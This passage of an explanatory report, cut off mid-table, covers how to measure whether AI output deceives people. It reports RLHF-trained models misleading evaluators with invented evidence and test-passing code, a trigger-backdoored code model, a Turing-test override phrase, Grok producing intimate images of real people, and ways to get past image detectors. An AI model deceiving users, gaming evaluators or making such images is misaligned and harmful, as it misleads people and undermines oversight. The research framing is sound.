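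Debriefing seems to correct false beliefs reasonably well. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports an experiment with 443 people on fabricated political scandals, presented as deepfake videos, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes gave some people false memories of the scandals, but weren't consistently more effective than text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after debriefing. However, a researcher's full explanation at the end of a study is probably more persuasive than a correction someone scrolls past online.

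### Whether people know they are talking to an AI

A chatbot may leave users with the false belief that they are talking to a person. The best-known test of this is the imitation game, or Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two experiments with five-minute games, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a third with fifteen-minute games.

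In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose which of them was human. The researchers instructed every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak system. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the AI as the human.

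| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific users, 5 minutes | Prolific users, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A score of 50% would mean that interrogators couldn't tell the AI from the person. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored 73% across the two groups, so interrogators were responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, as people did with some AI-made faces. Most interrogators made small talk, and they often judged by linguistic style. Those who typed something strange, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, were right most often, but few tried either.

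Jones and Bergen treat a system as passing if interrogators don't identify the human significantly more often than chance, which makes passing easier in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 without a persona passes among Prolific users, but it played only 76 games with them. Interrogators judged it to be the human in 42% of those games, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 53%. The result for GPT-4.5 with a persona is much stronger, because interrogators judged it to be the human significantly more than 50% of the time in both groups.

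Time limits may also help the AI. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran 37 games with no time limit, and only one interrogator mistook GPT-4 Turbo for the human. They suggest that short games may explain the earlier successes. The fifteen-minute experiment counts against this, since both models with personas still passed. LLaMa's score among Prolific users did fall from 65% to 56% with the longer limit, but chance could explain this, as the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 20 points. GPT-4 Turbo was a different model from those that passed, so the lack of a time limit is only one possible reason for its failure.

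The EU requires providers to tell users they are talking to an AI unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. These results weaken any claim that it is obvious. Interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting the AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones said people should be much less confident that strangers they meet online are human.

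However, the experiments don't measure how obvious it is that an ordinary helpdesk chatbot is an AI. Every language model was trying to pass as human, whereas most commercial assistants aren't. The interrogators also had to choose one partner as the human even when they were unsure. They chose ELIZA in about a fifth of its games, sometimes because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude, so hardly any system could satisfy the European Commission's "almost no doubt left" in this kind of test.

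To test whether it is obvious to people that they are talking to an AI, a provider could let them use the product and then ask who or what they had been talking to. A second group would talk to human staff through the same interface, to show how often people say "AI" when they have been talking to a human. The provider should repeat the test for each business customer that gives the chatbot a name or personality, because the persona raised GPT-4.5's overall score from 36% to 73%.

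An AI can also pretend to be a particular person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chatbot that imitates one of the authors, using ten years of that author's messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the chatbot together, and 13 of 20 identified the author. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so they may have been guessing or fairly good at telling the two apart. The game gave players a topic to discuss, partly to prevent questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which a suspicious friend would probably ask.

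### Convincing answers that are wrong

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, a second program learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that this program scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that sound right, the model can learn to produce more of them.

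Wen and colleagues tested this with small models that are now several years old. In the reading task, 35 people judged a model's answers to questions about a long passage. Each person saw two possible answers and the model's argument for one, and had three minutes to decide which was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers compared answers from before and after RLHF, without telling the judges which were which. To compare how often people accepted wrong answers, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

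| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, trained on two easy tests per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of more answers after RLHF, but the models' accuracy barely improved. In the first version of the reading task, people's judgments of the trained models' answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. People were not putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the models were trained. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the few tests that people wrote for them.

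The time limits matter because the judges couldn't read the whole passage carefully in three minutes. The programming result also depends on a reward that the researchers designed to imitate hurried checking. When they rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training models to win approval can be harmful, but the percentages don't apply to current models. *Machine Bullshit* similarly found that RLHF significantly increased models' disregard for the truth.

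*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tests how explanations that accompany answers affect "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave reasons for and against an answer.

False trust differs from the rates in the table, which are shares of the wrong answers. It depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept 80% of a model's correct answers and 65% of its wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, as in the false trust experiment, the false trust rate is

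(0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 45%.

If only 5% of answers are wrong, false trust falls to about 4%, even though people are no better at noticing errors. An evaluator comparing two models should report both false trust and the share of wrong answers that people believe, because a more accurate model can have less false trust and still be more convincing when it is wrong.

### Whether deception requires intent

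Wen and colleagues distinguish misleading behaviour that developers cause deliberately, for example by instructing a model to deceive, from misleading behaviour that emerges through ordinary training. If deception requires intent, the emergent kind might count only as error. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, describe deceiving people as causing them to believe something false. Frankfurt's idea of bullshit falls between these two definitions, because it concerns a speaker who doesn't care whether a statement is true.

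Requiring intent separates liars from people who make honest mistakes, which matters for blame, and also covers failed attempts. If a chatbot tried to convince residents that the councillor was corrupt and nobody believed it, a belief test would detect no deception, but the chatbot's developer would still want to know about the attempt.

It is hard to establish what a language model intends, or whether it intends anything, and examining its internal activity doesn't yet solve this. Earlier researchers trained a model to write faulty programs when its input contained a certain trigger, and they could detect those programs almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without being instructed to, and it did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception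 may therefore miss deception that arises from ordinary training.

An audience-based definition avoids the question of what the model intends. It also fits the councillor's case better, because his neighbours think he took a bribe whether or not the chatbot meant them to. But it can count a clear, accurate answer as deceptive if people read it carelessly. The group that reads the complete answer helps correct for this by showing how many people would get the facts wrong anyway. If a law also requires intent or malice, lawyers would have to prove it with other evidence, such as the instructions someone gave the chatbot.

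### What labels and warnings change

Many laws deal with misleading AI output by requiring a label, but a label can change what people believe about a message's source without changing what they believe about its content. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled the message as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave it no label. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it.

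The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The average change with the AI label differed by 0.11 points from the change with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. At most, the label plausibly removed a little under a fifth of the effect. But the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, which gave readers less reason to discount them, so the experiment is better evidence about persuasion than about deception. Calling the AI an "expert" may also have offset any distrust.

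Other studies seem to conflict with this result. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if the label said an AI had written them. The conflict may arise partly because, as Gallegos and colleagues point out, people's ratings of an argument don't reliably predict whether it changes their minds. Similarly, in *From AI labels to trust*, labels made videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share. According to Clark and Lewandowsky, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) found that labels reduced belief in the content but hardly changed whether people said they would engage with it.

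Even when a warning does reduce belief, much of the effect can remain. In the second Carter experiment, 86.5% of viewers who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of it. A general warning that deepfakes exist reduced this to 62.5%, and a warning that this particular video was a deepfake reduced it to 47.1%. Since 10.4% of the control group also judged him guilty, the specific warning removed about half of the video's effect:

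(86.5 − 47.1) / (86.5 − 10.4) ≈ 52%.

The groups were small, so this is a rough estimate. In a third experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky used a deepfake of a fictional vegan influencer seeming to confess to eating meat. The specific warning reduced the share of people who believed, based on the video, that the influencer ate meat, from 87.5% to 56.0%. Of the 30 warned viewers who said the video was a deepfake, half still relied on it. Spearing and colleagues combined a warning with information discrediting the speaker, a supposed witness who had fraud convictions, but this reduced the deepfake's effect by only about half.

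Warnings can also make people doubt genuine material. A false deepfake warning on the real Carter video reduced the share of people who judged him guilty because of the video from 89.7% to 65.8%. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found a similar effect for text, because people distrusted labelled headlines even if they were true or a human had written them. They seem to have assumed that AI had written the headlines entirely. If only some items are labelled, people may trust the unlabelled ones more. Mitrevska and colleagues cite evidence that this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works.

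An experiment with one labelled message would miss this effect on unlabelled messages. To measure it, an evaluator could show two groups the same feed, with labels on some of the false posts for only one group, then compare how much each group believes every post. In journalism, evidence is limited even from the simpler kind of experiment. A systematic review, *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, found only ten studies that dealt with disclosure, and several of them changed the supposed author along with the disclosure.

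### Where belief tests go wrong

The questions in a test can make people suspicious. Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that asking directly whether a video was a deepfake may have prompted people to say yes. To disguise the purpose of their first experiment, they asked people to summarise the hit-and-run in their own words, then asked five unrelated questions, such as whether the police had handled it well, before any about the politician's guilt. The ratings alone gave much the same results as the ratings and summaries together, so the direct questions about guilt probably had little effect on people's answers. Asking whether something is fake or AI-generated carries a greater risk of influencing them.

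Instructions can have the same effect. Turing test interrogators know that one of their partners is an AI, and the people who judged answers in Wen and colleagues' study knew that some of the answers were wrong.

What people say they believe can also differ from what they rely on. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but were just as willing to use the advice. Similarly, in the first Carter experiment, warned viewers thought the official less suitable for public office than the control group did. A test that asked only whether the video was fake would have missed this. Better still, an evaluator could give people a decision with real consequences, such as which of two councillors' chosen charities receives a small donation. People may have other reasons for their choice,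 so this test also needs a control group.

Short tests miss effects that develop slowly. The viewers in the Carter experiments answered within minutes of the warning. After a month, they might remember the accusation and forget the warning, or forget both. Jones and Bergen suggest Turing tests lasting one hour or several, but even these would be short compared with months of conversation with a companion chatbot.

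For companion chatbots, an evaluator could randomly assign new users to answer the question on the first day, after a week or after a month. Each person would answer only once, so the question couldn't make them suspicious in later conversations. The evaluator should also contact people who have stopped using the chatbot. If they left because they realised it wasn't human, a survey of the remaining users would exaggerate how many people it fools.

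## Using automated classifiers in place of viewers

Belief tests with human participants are practical for dozens or hundreds of outputs. Grok, the chatbot on X, posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days around the start of 2026 (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). No panel could judge that many, so platforms and researchers use classifiers, which can score every image and usually give the same image the same score each time. This consistency makes them reliable, but they are valid only if they predict what viewers would believe.

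### What a classifier learns to predict

Engineers train a detector of AI origin on camera photographs and generated images, each labeled with its known source. The detector learns which textures, noise patterns or other traces separate the two. How a picture looks to people has no effect on its label. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test collection in which the label depends only on the picture's original source, even if someone has since printed it and photographed the printout.

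Even a perfect detector would therefore measure only whether an image was AI-made, not what viewers believe about it. It would correctly flag an AI-made newspaper cartoon of the councillor, though nobody would mistake the cartoon for a photograph.

A predictor of human ratings is closer to what an evaluator needs. To build one, a researcher shows a panel several thousand pictures, records the share of people who take each one for a photograph, and trains a program to predict that share from the picture. Developers already use similar programs in RLHF to predict which chatbot answers people will approve of. But a rating predictor can only reproduce the judgments its panel made in the setting where they saw the pictures. A program trained on strangers' ratings can't learn that a councillor's neighbours would recognise him. The ratings also go out of date. Players of Müller and Choong's listening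 game accepted fewer real recordings as genuine in 2026 than in 2021, so a program trained on the earlier answers would now overestimate how many people believe a genuine recording.

Evaluators can also prompt a general vision or language model to judge outputs, which requires no training. The prompt determines what is measured. The model serves as a detector of AI origin when asked "Is this picture AI-generated?" and as a content classifier when asked "Is the person in this picture wearing underwear?" If told to answer as an ordinary resident would, it serves as a simulated respondent.

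### People and machines judging the same pictures

A classifier can stand in for viewers only if it makes the same mistakes they do. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, compared people's mistakes with models' mistakes. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from every description. Online, 136 people each saw 20 pictures, half of them real, and judged which were generated. Four general models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400 pictures. Developers have since released newer models, so the study's exact rates are out of date.

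| Pictures called AI-made | People | Average of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 98% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% | 15% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 49% | 6% |

People had a sensitivity (d') of about 0.76 and almost no bias toward either answer. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they missed most fakes from the four harder generators. Averaging each judge's accuracy on real and fake pictures gives 65% for people and 66% to 79% for the models. The models were therefore somewhat better at detecting AI origin, but much more inclined to answer "real".

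The models' verdicts also didn't reflect everything the models had detected. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with the judge's stated confidence to rank the pictures by how synthetic they seemed. Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake above a real photograph 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. With a lower threshold for answering "AI-made", Gemini would catch more fakes but also mislabel more real photographs.

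People and models also tended to be wrong about different pictures. The correlation between people's correctness and each model's was only 0.26 to 0.34, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. Tan and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people and models could catch each other's mistakes. But an evaluator who wants to know what viewers believe has reason not to substitute these models for people. The true correlation with people is probably higher than measured, because each picture had fewer than three human judgments on average, and the resulting noise lowers the measured correlation.

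People called 51% of the real receipts fake, often because of creases or warping that are normal in printed paper. The models accepted every real receipt. But one participant rejected a generated picture of burnt toast beside fresh tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would serve them together, while all four models called it real. Nearly all the participants who explained their answers wrote in Chinese, so another audience might find different pictures suspicious.

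Having several models vote wouldn't solve the problem, because a vote can't correct a mistake that they all make. If the four models made mistakes independently, they would all miss the same fake about 10% of the time, but they did so for 38.8% of the fakes. Most of this gap seems to arise because the models tend to miss fakes from the same generators. Multiplying the four models' miss rates separately for each generator, then averaging the results, gives an expected rate of about 29%.

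Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) claim in *MIRROR* that their detector now identifies AI-generated images better than people do. It learns common patterns from real photographs, tries to reconstruct a new picture from those patterns, and uses the parts that don't fit as evidence of AI origin. They recruited 50 people, including specialists in computer vision and in detecting AI images, and used more than 30,000 images from 27 generators. The detector scored 89.6%, compared with 88.3% for visual experts and 76.9% for lay users.

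The comparison may be less favourable than it looks. Liu and colleagues describe the 89.6% figure as balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on real pictures and on generated ones. But some other detectors in the same table score as low as 0.1% for certain generators, and a balanced accuracy that low would mean they also misclassified almost every real photograph. The table more plausibly shows the share of generated images that each detector caught, in which case a program that called every picture AI-made would score 100%.

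The experiment does give good evidence that detecting AI origin differs from predicting what people will believe. The detector caught 89.5% of the generated images that people had rated as highly realistic or taken unusually long to judge, almost the same as its overall rate. Its verdict is therefore of very little use for predicting which pictures would fool people. The realism ratings would be more useful for that, and a researcher could train a model on them to predict how realistic people would find new images.

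Li and colleagues tested 17 detectors, 10 general models and 192 people. The best detector was right 89.6% of the time, though the researchers had trained most of the detectors partly on pictures from the same collection. GPT-4o reached 84.1% without such training. People were right 65.1% of the time about everyday scenes and 54.5% of the time about subjects such as war, disasters and politics. After seeing a few more examples, they improved to 73.3% and 64.5%. Some of that improvement could come from repetition, because they may have judged the same pictures in both rounds, which is consistent with the numbers of test pictures and participants' trials.

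Participants' descriptions of their own bias were misleading. In the group that judged pictures of war, disasters and similar subjects, 89% said that when unsure they would lean towards calling a picture AI-generated. Yet in the first round this group called only about 28% of the pictures AI-generated, although half were. Li and colleagues describe a "trust crisis" based on these self-reports, but participants' judgments leaned strongly towards "real".

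### Checking a classifier against a panel

Before using a classifier, an evaluator should compare its labels with those of a panel of viewers on pictures it wasn't trained on. The panel should match the reference audience and see the pictures in the right setting. Otherwise, close agreement with the panel might not show that the classifier can predict how the reference audience would perceive the pictures.

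A high percentage of agreement isn't enough, because two judges who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, provide a good example. They used a general model, Qwen3.5, to study sexualised images that X users had asked Grok to make. Two people checked whether the model had named the public figures in the images correctly, and they agreed 90.6% of the time. But both answered "correct" so often that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, so kappa was only

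(0.906 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.53.

The evaluator should also check errors separately for different kinds of picture and viewer. In an invented example, a classifier agrees with 93% of 360 younger residents about the councillor's picture but only 60% of 40 older ones. Overall agreement is still about 90%, which would hide the failure on the older residents, who could decide the case under the EU's guidelines on deep fakes. Errors can also depend on who is in the picture, as with the face-matching scores that agreed less well with people's ratings of Black and Asian celebrities.

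Disagreement between viewers limits how well any classifier can predict their judgments. If 60% of viewers take a picture for a photograph, the best single label is "photograph", and it will match a randomly chosen viewer only 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen viewers would agree even less often, 52% of the time. A classifier can therefore match viewers more often than they match each other just by predicting the majority label, without understanding the picture better than they do.

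For pictures that divide people, it is better for the classifier to predict the share of people who would believe them. A panel of viewers gives only an estimate of that share. With 20 viewers and a true share of 60%, the estimate's standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. Even a classifier that predicted the true share exactly would typically seem to be off by about that much, so the evaluator needs more viewers per picture or has to allow for this noise when judging the classifier.

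Some labels that people struggle to apply consistently are even harder for a model. When two annotators in the Grok research sorted the people depicted into roles such as celebrity, content creator or private individual, their kappa was only 0.44. The model's labels matched the labels they later agreed on in 52% of cases. Fontana and colleagues point out that identifying someone's role often requires a web search, which the model couldn't do. If people can't apply a category consistently, an evaluator should revise it before trying to automate it.

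### Correcting a count for the classifier's errors

A platform may want to know what share of its pictures would break a rule. A classifier will miss some real cases and flag some harmless pictures, but an evaluator who knows its sensitivity and specificity can correct the total. Sensitivity here means the share of true cases that the classifier catches, not the d' of earlier experiments. Specificity is the share of harmless pictures that it does not flag.

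If the true share is π, the classifier flags

π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

of all the pictures. Rearranging this gives

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With invented numbers, a classifier flags 4% of the pictures and has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. The corrected share is

(0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%.

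In 100,000 pictures, about 2,410 would be true cases. The classifier would catch around 2,050 of them and wrongly flag around 1,950 harmless pictures, so about half of its 4,000 flags would be wrong. This happens despite a specificity of 98% because harmless pictures are so common that 2% of them is nearly as many as all the true cases.

The corrected share also depends heavily on the specificity. At 97%, it would be 1.2%, and at 96% it would be zero, because false alarms would account for every flag. A specificity of 98% estimated from 200 harmless pictures has a 95% confidence interval of about two percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell a corrected share of 2.4% from zero. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way takes about 3,000 pictures.

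The correction also assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in the validation sample and on the platform. If the platform has more swimwear adverts than the sample did, a classifier that confuses them with intimate images will have lower specificity on the platform. The formula doesn't reveal such differences, although a negative estimate would show that something had gone wrong.

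### Combining machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference corrects a large set of machine labels with a small set of human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to calculate valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the machine makes its predictions. For a simple average, the estimate is

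average machine label in the large set + average of (human label − machine label) in the small set.

*PERRY* (2025) explains that the machine labels make the estimate more efficient, and the term for the difference between the machine and human labels removes the machine labels' bias.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier predicts that most viewers would take 30% of 100,000 generated pictures for photographs. The evaluator randomly selects another 500 pictures from the same source and shows each to a panel. The panel's majority takes 36% of these for photographs, while the classifier predicts 31%. The classifier was 5 points too low in this sample, so the estimate for the whole collection is

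30% + (36% − 31%) = 35%.

The precision of the combined estimate depends on how often the classifier and the panel disagree. Suppose that, of the 500 pictures, 45 are labeled "photograph" only by the panel and 20 only by the classifier. The 95% confidence interval is then about 35% ± 3.1 points. The panel's answers alone would give 36% ± 4.2 points, and the panel would have to judge about 900 pictures to match the combined method's precision. Adding the classifier therefore usefully reduces the panel's work, but the panel still has to judge 500 pictures.

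Treating the 100,000 machine labels as human labels would give a precise but probably wrong estimate of 30% ± 0.3 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan a study this way overestimate its ability to detect an effect and so recruit too small a sample. The paper gives formulas for how many human labels are needed.

A poor classifier can make the basic estimate less precise than one based on the panel's answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the classifier's output a weight, λ, calculated from the data. At λ = 1 the result is the basic estimate, and at λ = 0 it uses only the panel's answers.

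The human-labelled pictures must be a random sample of the collection, or the evaluator has to account for how they were chosen. If the panel rated only pictures the classifier had flagged, the evaluator would learn nothing about the ones the classifier missed. The method also can't correct for a panel whose judgments don't reflect those of the real audience. If strangers rated the 500 pictures without captions, the estimate and its confidence interval would be accurate only for what strangers believe when they see no captions.

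### Counting sexualised images made with Grok

Several groups used classifiers to estimate how many sexualised images Grok was posting in public. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used one model to find images containing women and another to find sexual ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also used an AI tool, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer questions about each image. Fontana and colleagues combined a model's labels with human review.

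| Source | Material | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal attire, such as a bikini | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, from 29 December to about 8 January | A photorealistic person in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or images of sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
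| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations, 19 February to 27 March | The user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person, and Grok complied | 3% |

The fall from 65% to 3% doesn't show how well X's restrictions worked. X limited Grok's image editing in January, before Fontana and colleagues began collecting data, but their definition was also much narrower than the Center for Countering Digital Hate's. A picture of someone in an ordinary swimsuit would count under the Center's definition even if nobody had asked for anything sexual.

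The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the organisation flagged 12,995 of its 20,000 images (65%) and extrapolated to a total of about 3 million. Chance variation in a random sample that large is less than one percentage point, so classifier errors matter much more. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports an F1 score of 95% for the tool. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases that the tool catches, and different pairs of values can produce the same score. If every flag was right, the tool missed nearly 10% of the true cases, and the real share would be about 72%. If it caught every true case, nearly 10% of its flags were wrong, and the real share would be about 59%. In both cases, more than half the images were sexualised by this definition.

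The estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain because it comes from only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Small classifier errors also matter a great deal when the share is this low. A tool with a specificity of 99.5% would wrongly flag about 100 of 20,000 images even if none showed a child. Human checks are therefore essential, and Red Hot Cyber reports that the organisation checked these images by hand. Even a careful reviewer can only judge how old someone looks, especially if the person is invented.

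None of the January figures is a count of non-consensual images of identifiable people. Engadget notes that the Center for Countering Digital Hate didn't consider the prompts, so the Center's total includes both altered photographs of real people and images of people Grok invented. A regulator enforcing the EU's ban on nudification apps would need to separate the two.

Fontana and colleagues came closer to measuring this. Their model compared the pictures before and after Grok's edit and flagged 2,643 conversations as ones in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. One person reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, so about 42% of the flags were wrong. The researchers used a single reviewer to limit how many people saw disturbing material. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person depicted and may have consented.

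The validation sample is weak evidence for the researchers' view that the model missed few cases. The model caught about 98% of the true requests and compliant replies in the sample, but half of the 200 conversations came from flagged conversations, which made up only 5% of the full data. The model probably missed about one case in the sample. If that was a genuine case among the 100 unflagged conversations, it would represent around 470 in the full data, and the true share would be about 4% instead of 3%. This estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for one case in 100 runs from almost 0 to about 5%. Reviewing a few thousand randomly chosen unflagged conversations would give a much better estimate, and most of them would be harmless to look at.

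### New generators, compressed pictures and attempts to pass

Classifiers can fail suddenly when a new generator appears. The MIRROR detector caught over 99% of the images from several generators but only 63.5% of those from Google's Imagen 4. Another detector in the same test, B-Free, caught 99.8% of images from PixArt-α but only 18.1% of those from OpenAI's GPT-Image. A classifier's average accuracy over many generators may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the one people currently use.

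The same detector can perform very differently from one study to another. UnivFD detected 65% of the original AI images in Li and colleagues' test, 80% in Liu and colleagues' test and none of the 1,200 in Tan and colleagues' test. The first two groups each retrained it on images they chose, while Tan and colleagues ran it with a threshold of 0.5. A useful report therefore has to specify the detector's version, training data and threshold.

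Ordinary sharing can affect detection as much as a new generator does. Li and colleagues sent each picture through messaging and social media apps two to six times. Separately, they scanned or photographed printouts and photographed pictures on screens. The table shows the share of AI-made pictures that people, GPT-4o and a few of the detectors caught. People's results are from before they saw the extra examples.

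| Judge | Original | After sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (detector) | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| DIRE (detector) | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| DRCT-ConvB (detector) | 94% | 93% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| People, everyday scenes | 65% | 47% | 42% |
| People, war, politics and similar | 46% | 23% | 29% |

SAFE's collapse is purely an error, because sharing a picture doesn't change its origin. For people, the lower rates partly reflect a real change in how authentic the picture looks, since compression can hide flaws that would have revealed a fake. An evaluator should therefore give both the panel and the classifier the version of the councillor's picture that circulated in the local group, not the original file. A classifier unaffected by compression would be ideal for establishing provenance, but it would miss part of what makes the shared picture convincing.

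People can also select pictures that get past a classifier. Suppose a detector catches 90% of a generator's images, and a forger can run the detector too. If the forger generates ten images and the detector's results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and the forger can post only that one. Tan and colleagues also point out that someone can remove a generator's hidden watermark by having a second program repaint the picture slightly.

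A developer who trains an image generator to score well on a classifier may teach it to exploit the classifier's mistakes, even without meaning to deceive anyone. If the classifier detects AI-generated images, the generator could learn to remove invisible traces without changing how real its pictures look. If the classifier predicts human ratings, the generator could learn to make pictures that do fool people, or odd ones that only the classifier rates as convincing. Training could therefore make the generator better at misleading people as well as making the scores meaningless, since the models that Wen and colleagues trained on human approval became more persuasive when wrong. A developer can keep a separate classifier out of training for later tests, but someone still needs to show a random sample of the new generator's pictures to people who had no part in training the generator or the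 classifiers.

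## Using language models as simulated ordinary people

A language model can also replace the panel. The evaluator tells the model to answer as an ordinary person, such as a retired bus driver in the councillor's town, then repeats this with hundreds of other invented residents. A thousand simulated respondents cost a few dollars, while a mock trial with human jurors can cost tens of thousands.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes that judges and regulators use such simulations to find out what ordinary people consider reasonable. The main example is the Pepsi commercial. A judge in Wood's position could ask models to answer as the teenagers Pepsi was aiming at, and would then have to justify departing from their answers. This assumes a judge a little more open to such evidence than Wood, who refused to let Leonard gather evidence about other viewers. But most judges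 have no survey in front of them, and a simulation could give them something to compare with their own reaction.

### Treating each session as a participant

Asking a model about the Pepsi commercial would be a poor test. Its training data probably includes Wood's opinion and years of commentary on it, so the model could repeat her conclusion without being able to simulate how teenagers watch television. Models also tend to give the answer that a user seems to want. If a prompt contains two versions of a story, the model may treat them differently because the comparison seems to call for it.

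Arbel deals with these problems by borrowing the design of a randomised trial. A model accessed through its programming interface starts each session with no memory of any other, so Arbel counts each session as a separate participant. The researcher randomly assigns each session one of two versions of a scenario that differ in a single fact. The prompt usually includes a persona, with a name, age, ethnicity, political leaning and short character sketch. The model then gives a rating, and the researcher compares the average ratings for the two versions. Because each session includes only one version, the model can't adjust its answer to fit the other. The comparison also doesn't require a model's 6 out of 10 to mean the same as a person's.

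The scenarios should be unlikely to appear in the model's training data. Arbel's own tests only partly meet this condition, because they repeat experiments that law reviews published in 2020 and 2021. A model that had learned the published findings could reproduce them in every session, even if the researcher kept the sessions fully separate. Arbel concedes that some leakage is possible.

Unlike surveying more people, running more sessions doesn't bring an estimate any closer to the public's view. Ten thousand sessions give a very precise estimate of how the model answers, so a tiny p-value is evidence only about the model.

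### Negligence, consent and a hidden fee

Arbel first repeated Jaeger's study of negligence. Participants read about accidents that someone could have prevented by taking a precaution. Jaeger varied how common the precaution was (10% or 90% of people took it) and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. Legal textbooks emphasise the cost, but Jaeger's participants cared much more about what other people did. Arbel gave the same scenarios to seven models, each with 99 personas and again without any. The table shows how much each change raised the negligence score on a 21-point scale.

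| Change | People | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
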